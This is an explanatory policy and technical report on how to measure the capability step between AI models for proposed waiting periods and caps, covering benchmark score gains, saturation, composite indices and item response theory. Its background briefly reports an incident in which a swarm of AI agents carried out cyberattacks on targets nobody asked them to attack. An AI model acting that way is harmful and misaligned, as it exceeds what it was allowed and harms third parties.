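# Benchmark gains and composite capability indices as the measure of a permitted step between AI models

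## Why a limit on capability steps needs a unit

AI companies improve their models in steps. A developer trains a new model, tests it, uses it internally and usually sells access to it weeks or months later, when work on the next model has already begun. Some proposals to slow AI development would restrict the size or timing of these steps. A step cap limits how much more capable a new model may be than a stated earlier model, called the reference model. A waiting period allows a step of any size, but if the new model is much more capable than the reference model, its developer must hold it back from some or all uses for a set number of days.

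Either rule depends on a test of how much more capable one model is than another. Someone has to choose a quantity, measure it in both models and compare the difference with a limit written down beforehand. Otherwise the developer and the regulator can disagree in good faith about whether the rule applies to the same two models.

Such a test usually relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems or a collection of software faults to repair. A model's score is normally the share of tasks it gets right. The score gain is the new model's score minus the reference model's, so if the new model scores 72% and the reference model scores 60%, the score gain is 12 percentage points. Each benchmark covers one kind of work, so researchers also compute composite indices, which give each model a single number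 based on its scores on many benchmarks. One public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Other possible units include pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training.

### The waiting periods proposed in November 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow capability growth so that work on risks could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them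 to attack. Among other steps, Amodei called for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more concrete plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement (the waiting period), and pacing of the frontier in general. His argument for the speed limit starts from the fact that self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have for years used AI models to write code that filters training data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and few people object. At the other extreme, models would build their successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt. A law has to draw a line somewhere between these, and he proposes using a delay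 to draw it.

The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it considerably. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reproduces the wording of the restriction, under which "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve later frontier models during that time. The passage gives the wait in days but does not quantify "significantly greater" or name a reference model. The comparison could be with the company's previous release, its best internal model, or the best model anyone has built, and these can differ noticeably in capability.

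Anthropic's own version is shorter and has a different trigger. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It may still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei calls the trial an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He defends the short wait by arguing that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting at once on the next generation (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

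"Advances the frontier" is an easier test to apply than "significantly greater" because it only requires ranking the models. If the new model is even slightly better than the previous best, the 14 days begin. That is workable for a company imposing a two-week wait on itself. A 90-day wait would be a heavy burden if it applied to every slight improvement, which is presumably why the legal proposal includes the word "significantly". Even a ranking can fail if the new model is better at programming but worse at chemistry.

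Most of the early criticism concerned the number of days. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop building such models altogether, supposed that six more generations of Claude remain before the company loses control, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ran the proposal through the group's model of AI progress. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Because the two sets of estimates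 share a model, they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

Lifland assumed, "generously", that the wait applied to every incremental improvement. With a real threshold, improvements below it would go straight into research, so his figures for the long wait are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Gould and Bostock attribute the modest delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. How much a wait slows research therefore depends on the gap between the model on hold and the best one still permitted, and that gap is a capability step. Two laws with the same 60-day wait would be very different if one applied it after a tiny step and the other only after a huge one.

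Nineteen days before Amodei's second essay, Anna Wang (2026) set out a more detailed variant in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For the next X days, the developer may continue training the checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Wang decided against blocking further training as well, partly because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

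The wait applies to a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait". An absolute floor exempts many harmless models, and a developer is penalized if it says that a family falls outside the rule and later finds that it does not. This wording also gives no number for "substantially", but Wang does name a reference model, and it is a good choice. Suppose the threshold were 5 points on some index and a company produced a series of models, each 3 points better than the one before. If the law compared each model with its immediate predecessor, none would ever have to wait, and after ten models the company would be 30 points ahead. Under Wang's rule, the first model would be 3 points above the last one to complete a wait and would not have to wait, but the second would be 6 points above it and would.

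A waiting period may not need a capability test. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and a co-author, 2026) describes a lag under which companies may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old. An auditor could check this from the models' dates. The paper also discusses a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, which requires no comparison between models. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would add a similarly observable condition, that a model must be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor.

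These rules avoid the measurement problem, but they have drawbacks. A lag based only on age holds back every new model, including a small one or a repaired version of an old one that is safer and no more capable. Wang has to allow an emergency exemption for roughly the second case. The need to measure capability also tends to return. The same comparison of lags and compute caps describes two rules that require a capability scale: an alternative lag, under which companies may use models at most as capable as those they trained X months ago, and a "freeze", a fixed capability level above which no model may do AI research.

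People already talk about steps in index points. Brinton's November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that companies should do AI research only with models they have released. Brinton gives the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, over the days from late February to late September, as about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Someone writing a threshold would have to decide whether 5 points is "substantial."

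### Earlier attempts to put a number on a step

The idea of a numerical limit predates these proposals. In a 2023 online discussion of a plan to limit the growth of training compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of about 1.6), one reader suggested limiting results instead. The average score on a basket of leading benchmarks would be allowed to rise by no more than a set percentage each year. This limit would cover gains from fine-tuning and better methods as well as from more computing power. Companies already ranked their models on these benchmarks, so past scores could be used to calibrate the limit.

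Another commenter compared the basket to the one economists use to measure inflation, which they revise as people's purchases change, and suggested keeping a direct limit on compute and using the basket to adjust it. One weakness raised in the discussion was that a company under such a limit has a reason to branch out into fields outside the basket. The proposed fix was to add each new field at a low starting score and let that score grow by the same percentage as the rest, but nobody specified the percentage.

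Anthropic did once choose a number. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments about when the company tests and secures its models. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold jump in "effective compute" and every three months, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on a later revision, records. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) the trigger for a full assessment was a model "notably more capable" than the last one to have undergone such an assessment. A model met that description if it satisfied either of two conditions:

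- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, it was ahead by a factor of 4 or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had accumulated.

Effective compute converts a model's performance into the amount of training compute that an older baseline model's method would need to match it. Let P(C) be the performance that the baseline method reaches with training compute C, and let C₀ be the compute used to train the baseline model. A new model with performance s then represents an increase by the factor K that solves P(K·C₀) = s. Suppose that training the baseline model with four times the compute would have raised its score on the chosen tests from 50% to 58%. Any new model that scores 58% then counts as a fourfold step, even if it used better algorithms and no extra compute.

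By Anthropic's own estimates, a fourfold step was equal to a little under five months of progress. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote estimating that training compute grew 4.2 times a year from about 2018 to May 2024, that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after pretraining added a factor of 3, the last an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year. Without the informal third factor, which belongs more to the six-month condition, a fourfold step takes just under seven months.

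So the two conditions were set to trigger at roughly similar intervals. The fourfold condition measured capability, but the six-month condition used time because Anthropic did "not yet have a metric" for what fine-tuning and better prompting add. The company also described the measurement of effective compute as an open research question and reserved the right to replace that measure.

A fourfold step triggered a round of tests, but the policy did not forbid it. One footnote comes close to a step cap. If an assessment found a model just barely below a danger threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This was a discretionary power inside one company, but it had the reference model, unit and maximum that a cap needs.

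This part of the policy no longer gives a number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy still uses a quantity in its threshold for automated research, which the company would consider crossed if, among other conditions, aggregate capabilities advanced at double the expected rate. Anthropic illustrates doubling with effective compute, a scale on which equal ratios are equal steps. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold one, because two ninefold steps multiply.

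### Five requirements for a unit

These proposals and precedents suggest what a usable unit would have to do.

1. **Measurable before use.** The developer or an auditor has to be able to take the measurement before the model goes to work. Wang's rule applies from the first checkpoint that is substantially more capable, which may be a half-trained model that cannot yet hold a conversation. Evidence that arrives only after months of use, such as how much faster a company's researchers work with the model, comes too late to start a wait.

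2. **Comparable across companies and years.** A law would bind several developers at once and stay in force through many generations of models. Anthropic has the AECI, which includes benchmarks of its own, and OpenAI reports an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" for its GPT-6.2 models, as the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show. A limit of 5 points on one company's index may be looser or tighter than a limit of 5 points on another's. A basket of benchmarks that regulators keep revising has the same trouble across time.

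3. **Equal steps for equal amounts.** A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as a rise from 70 to 80. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. If 5 points stand for a modest improvement among weak models and an enormous one among strong models, a cap of 5 points grows looser every year without anyone having voted to loosen it.

4. **Tied to the dangers behind the rule.** Amodei's worries were AI that accelerates AI research and agents that carry out cyberattacks. A unit that mostly registers better answers to school mathematics could hold up harmless models and let a dangerous one through. Anthropic's fourfold test counted only "risk-relevant domains" for this reason, although somebody then has to decide which domains those are, and some dangers will be new.

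5. **Hard to manipulate.** The reader who proposed the basket of benchmarks thought that researchers would have no incentive to cheat, since they could not publish results above the limit. That holds for researchers who want to publish. A company that wants to use a model privately gains from a small measured step, and it can get one by testing the new model carelessly or by coaxing a higher score out of the reference model. Wang's penalty for wrongly declaring a model family exempt would deter some of this, provided that an auditor can repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

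## Score gains on single benchmarks and simple averages

The simplest step cap lets a new model score at most a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points, above the reference model on one benchmark. An auditor with access to both models can check this directly. But a 10-point gain represents more progress in some parts of the scale than in others.

### Points, errors and odds

We can compare steps from 50% to 60%, from 85% to 95% and from 98% to 99% by the difference in scores, by the share of the old model's errors that the new model eliminates, or by the difference in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm (ln) of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and ln 1 is 0. At 60% the odds are 1.5 to 1, and ln 1.5 is 0.41, so the step from 50% to 60% measures 0.41.

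| Step | Score gain | Fall in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 20% | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 points | 67% | 1.21 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 point | 50% | 0.70 |

By score gain, the first two steps are equal and the last is tiny. By share of errors removed or by log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is bigger than the step from 50% to 60%. These two measures give different results at the bottom of the scale. A model that goes from 1% to 2% removes only about a hundredth of its errors but gains 0.70 in log-odds, the same as a model that goes from 98% to 99%, because log-odds treat right and wrong answers symmetrically.

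Each count makes a different law. Here is the highest score that three possible caps would permit:

| Reference model's score | At most 10 points more | Errors at most halved | Odds at most doubled (0.69 in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 55% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The points rule has no effect once the reference model scores 90% or higher. The error rule is very loose for weak models, since it allows a jump from 10% to 55%. The odds rule is strict at both low and high scores, and from 90% upwards it sets nearly the same limit as the error rule.

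A score gain can be measured in percentage points, reduction in errors or log-odds, and none of the three is correct by default. Points make sense if every task is worth the same. On a test of 500 software faults, a 10-point gain always means 50 more faults repaired. Errors matter more when a job is a chain of steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step chain in 67% of attempts, and at 99% it completes 82%. Log-odds fit if each equal increase in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, as indices that estimate difficulty usually assume.

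That assumption can fail on any particular test. If half the questions are easy and half are extremely hard, models will quickly reach 50% and then stay there through a long period of real improvement, during which all three counts will show no gain.

### Floor, middle and ceiling

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. Epoch AI divides a benchmark's range into three parts. At the floor, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, or the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. In the middle, the score rises with capability. At the ceiling, a good model and an extremely good one both score close to 100%, and the benchmark is saturated.

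If each new model from a developer added 1 to the previous model's log-odds on a test, the scores would run roughly 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. A 10-point cap would allow the first two steps, block the next four and allow the last two, although all eight are the same size in log-odds.

Real models show the same pattern, and the steep part can fall in different places on different tests. Epoch AI lists scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition, and on the much harder FrontierMath. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38% and 6%, o3 scored 84% and 10%, and GPT-5 scored 91% and 27%, the last two with high reasoning effort. A 10-point cap on OTIS Mock AIME gains would therefore have blocked o3 (up 46 points) and then permitted GPT-5 (up 7), while the same cap on FrontierMath would have permitted o3 (up 4) and blocked GPT-5 (up 17). Which step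 is larger still depends on the test when gains are measured in log-odds. The step from GPT-4.1 to o3 is 2.15 on OTIS Mock AIME and 0.55 on FrontierMath, and the step from o3 to GPT-5 is 0.66 and 1.20.

Where a benchmark's scores rise steeply with capability, a cap on score gains can even block a model because it was given more time to reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% on the competition problems without extended reasoning and 69% with a large reasoning budget. On FrontierMath, the same change raised its score from 6% to 7%.

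A cap on score gains does not limit capability once a benchmark is saturated. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, published in 2020. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. A 2023 law that allowed a gain of 10 points over GPT-4 would have set the limit at 96.4%. But about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so even a far more capable model could not score much above 93%, or break that law, without cheating. OpenAI's later models scored 88.7% (GPT-4o, in 2024) and 90.2% (GPT-4.1, in 2025).

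Faulty questions also distort log-odds gains near the top of the scale. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the score rises by 3.8 points, or 0.37 in log-odds. Excluding the faulty 6.5% of questions, on the assumption that neither model earned marks on them, raises the log-odds gain to 0.81. If 8% of the questions were faulty, the gain would be 1.18. This close to the ceiling, the size of the step depends more on the estimate of how many questions are faulty than on the two models.

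Some programming tests also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI examined tasks models often fail and found that many had checks that reject working solutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on a scientific coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because the grader was failing code that was slow but correct. Such a repair raises the highest achievable score, and some models' scores, without any change in the models.

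### How long a benchmark lasts

Epoch AI puts the time to saturation at one to three years, but some recent cases are faster. Artificial Analysis added the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, to its index of model performance in August 2025 and removed them in January 2026. By then GPT-5.2 was scoring 96.88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, at the same time, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was scoring 90.1%. IFBench, a test of following instructions, was in the index from August 2025 until June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it as saturated. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, though it called the benchmark "exceptional".

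Humanity's Last Exam was written to be harder than MMLU, and scores on it started lower. The best score rose from 13.4% when the exam appeared in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. This is a gain of 31 points in little more than a year, and more than half of the test's range is still above the best score.

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure saturation systematically across 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. They defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, meaning that the gap was at most about 0.6 standard errors.

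The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. To stop huge tests from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as one with 100. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. Their measure also counts benchmarks on which the top models have similar low scores, where there may be plenty of room for improvement. Their finding that larger tests saturate less partly follows from the formula, because more questions mean less uncertainty.

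Private test sets in the study, which developers cannot train on directly, were no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence, since only 4 of the 60 test sets were private, but it is consistent with models reaching the maximum score by being good at the task, and not only by training on the test questions.

Saturation can appear as a wide range of uncertainty rather than a cluster of high scores. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model tends to fail at it. When Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve the hardest tasks in the set, METR could no longer put a useful upper limit on its ability, and the estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Anyone applying a cap on task length would have had to choose which end of that range to use.

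A law that named a single benchmark would probably still be in force after the benchmark had stopped being useful. The regulator would then have to choose a new test and a new limit in points, with no rule for converting the old limit into the new one.

### Marks for complete answers only

A test's scoring method can make steady improvement look sudden. GDP.pdf, a benchmark in Artificial Analysis's current index, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 grading criteria, about 13 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task.

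This example assumes for simplicity that a model meets each criterion independently and with the same probability. At 70% per criterion, it would pass 0.7¹³ of the tasks, or about 1%. At 80% it would pass 5%, at 90% it would pass 25%, and at 95% it would pass 51%. The steps from 70% to 80% and from 80% to 90% are equal when scored by criteria, but the first raises the whole-task score by about 4 points and the second by about 20. A 10-point cap on gains in the whole-task score would therefore permit the first step and block the second.

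Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument well known in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were missing in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers by their distance from the correct answer instead of as right or wrong, most of the abruptness disappeared. The scoring rule explains some of these jumps, but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks, models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

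Regulators also have good reason to accept all-or-nothing marking, because a cyberattack that completes 12 of its 13 stages has usually failed. If the danger lies in finished tasks, the jump from 5% to 25% is the main concern, and the smooth underlying trend is mainly useful as advance warning. Tests on which a single failed check can make a model fail the whole task now carry half the weight in Artificial Analysis's index.

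### Averages and their weights

Averaging several benchmarks seems an easy way to limit the effect of any one test's peculiarities. The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, combines nine tests. Four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) count for 25% each, and individual tests count for between 5% and 15% of the total. The step between two models is the weighted sum of the score gains on the nine tests.

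The weights determine how much a gain on each benchmark raises the index. A model that gains 20 points on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real software projects with a weight of 15%, moves up 3 points on the index. A gain of 20 points on GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 5%, adds 1 point. Gains and losses can also cancel. If a model gained 30 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (weight 10%) and lost 20 on FrontierCode, its index score would not change. Someone has to choose the weights, and the averaging method does not require them to reflect danger.

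One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects. Its scores are Elo ratings, the type used in chess, rather than percentages, and are based on comparisons between models' work. To include a rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rise of 100 Elo adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same rise would add 1.5 points.

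Replacing a test causes larger shifts. In January 2026 the company swapped three nearly solved tests for harder ones, including CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which the best model scored 11.6%. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2026), this lowered the top score on the index from 73 to 50.

A uniform fall would do no harm to a step cap, which depends only on differences. But the differences change too. In June the company upgraded three tests, removed IFBench and changed the weights. Five models have published scores from both sides of that revision, the earlier ones in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026):

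| Model | April 2026 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Under a cap of 5 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 would have been legal in April, when it was 3 points ahead, and illegal in June, when it was 9 points ahead. Kimi and DeepSeek swapped order in the ranking. The models' scores fell by different amounts, so no single correction converts the old scores into the new ones.

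Even routine maintenance of an index can change a model's score by a large amount relative to the steps that a cap would have to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, 4 points more than GPT-5.5 had in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the index's tests and updated the tasks in a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7, about two-thirds of the gap between the two OpenAI models.

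Version 5 of the index arrived in October with another new set of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 58. Claude Opus 5 had scored 63 in August under an earlier version, so comparing the two published numbers would make the newer model look 5 points worse. Raschka (2026), who maintains a public gallery of model designs, keeps scores from different versions apart for this reason. A law would also need both models to be run on the same version of the index, and on the same day if possible. Nobody does this automatically. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis had a total under version 5.

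The company seems aware of the conflict between keeping an index stable and keeping it useful. It held back updates during the summer's launches so that scores would stay comparable, but stopped doing so in September because frontier models were advancing too fast. With version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

It also said in August that the ranking of models was "largely consistent". That is useful to someone choosing a model to buy, but a step cap depends on the distances between models, which can change while the order stays the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows this in its estimate of how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for rising quality. Its quality measure estimates difficulty rather than taking a simple average, but it is also based on a set of benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmarks suspected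 of having leaked into training data barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 fall.

### The benchmark comparison in the EU's Code of Practice

European regulation already uses a comparison of benchmark scores with a reference model, but to decide what paperwork is required rather than whether a model may exist. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. For example, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators or, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, publish summaries of its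 safety reports.

The conditions stand in an appendix, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The developer applies them to each kind of risk separately, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. A reference model qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter's publication or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know it well enough, and have no other reason to think it dangerous. The new model must then meet three conditions:

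- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of the specific risk, the new model's scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

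The second condition is in effect a step cap of zero, applied to every benchmark separately. This avoids much of the trouble with averages, because there are no weights and a fall in one score cannot offset a rise in another. It also does not matter whether a 10-point difference means the same at 50% and at 85%, since the rule depends only on which score is higher.

Saturation remains a problem because if the reference model already scores at the ceiling, a far more capable model will tie with it and pass. The Code calls for benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude the worst cases if enforced. The third condition also obliges the developer to act on differences it knows about from other sources.

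The word "all" makes the test strict, perhaps stricter than its drafters intended. If two equally capable models are compared on ten benchmarks, with random noise in each score and no ties, the new model has a one in two chance of scoring lower on each benchmark, but only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring lower on all ten. The result then depends on the margin, and the Code gives no figure for it. The Code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors, which presumably means that a doubtful result should count against the exemption. It also allows developers to disregard "minor increases" in capability that bring no material increase in risk. This exception makes the size of a step matter again, and the developer is the first to judge that size.

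## How an index based on item response theory is computed

A simple average works only if every model has taken the same tests. Over several years no such set of tests exists, because the models of 2020 would score close to zero on today's hardest benchmarks and few people run today's models on the benchmarks of 2020. Similarly, when pupils sit different exams, their marks alone do not show who did better, because 60% on a hard exam may be a better result than 80% on an easy one.

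Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. It estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In the version Georg Rasch published in 1960, questions differ only in difficulty. In 1968 Allan Birnbaum added a second property, how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an equation of Birnbaum's type, with AI models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions.

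*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold. Averaging the available scores would have overrated models tested mainly on easy benchmarks.

### The equation

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

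The symbols have these meanings:

- C_m is the model's ability, which Epoch AI calls its capability. This is the number that becomes the ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope: how steeply the expected score rises with ability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

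A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, the other expected scores are:

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

In log-odds form, the equation is ln(s/(1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b), where s is the expected score. Dividing a gain in log-odds on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope, α_b, therefore gives the gain in ability. This puts gains on different benchmarks on the same scale.

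A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If all of them are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do nearly all, and the score shoots up over a short range of ability. If they range from trivial to extremely hard, the score climbs slowly. Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public ECI scale, but their slopes differ:

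| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At these slopes, a step cap of 5 ECI points would allow the expected odds of success to rise by a factor of about 1.5 on WeirdML (e^(5 × 0.08)) and about 2.9 on ARC-AGI (e^(5 × 0.21)).

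The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing and faulty questions give some benchmarks a narrower range. If a test's real maximum is 93.5%, the unadjusted equation treats a model that reaches it as still failing 6.5% of the valid tasks, and so may underestimate the model's ability.

Classical IRT uses the answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used overall benchmark scores instead, because they wanted as wide a range of tests as possible and question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, the way questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the index. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them as separate tests would roughly double the influence of the same questions.

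### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose there are two tests and three models, and only Model B has taken both tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken | 73% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% | 50% |

Model A has the highest average score and model C the lowest. We can apply the equation by hand if we assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and set the easy test's difficulty at 0.

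1. A scored 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty, which makes it 1.
2. B scored 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2.
3. B scored only 27% on the hard test, so B is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3.
4. C scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals the difficulty, which makes it 3.

The order is now reversed, and C is 2 units ahead of A. A and C never took the same test, but they can be compared because model B took both the easy test and the hard one. The equation also predicts that A would get 12% on the hard test and C would get 95% on the easy one. These predictions could be checked by running those two tests.

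The connection is fragile because the easy test is nearly saturated. If B had scored 91% on it instead of 88%, B's estimated ability would be 2.3, and the hard test's difficulty and C's ability would both rise to 3.3. C's lead over A would therefore grow, even though neither A's score nor C's had changed. In the middle of the range, the same 3-point gain (from 50% to 53%) would raise B's estimated ability by only 0.12 units.

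The step from B to C stays at 1 unit throughout because both models took the hard test. For a step cap, it therefore helps if the new and reference models have taken many of the same tests and those tests are hard enough for both.

The assumed slope matters even more. If the hard test's slope were 0.5 instead of 1, B's 27% would put it 2 units below the difficulty. The difficulty and C's ability would then both be 4, and the step from B to C would be twice as large. The four scores in the table fit either slope perfectly. Running Model A on the hard test could show which slope is right, since A should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 18% if it is 0.5. A 6-point difference in A's score would therefore change the measured step from B to C by a factor of two. In a real index, many models help to determine each slope, but the slope of a new benchmark with only a few scores is about as poorly determined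 as this one.

### Fitting the equation to real scores

In real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, as one does in the example, because models have particular strengths and weaknesses and test conditions vary. Ho and colleagues needed values for 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They fixed two of these 255 values in advance, which left about five scores for each value they still had to estimate.

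The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts all 1,324 scores, squares the difference between each prediction and the actual score, and adds up the squares. It then adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to make this sum smaller, until it can find no further improvement. The fit usually takes a few seconds.

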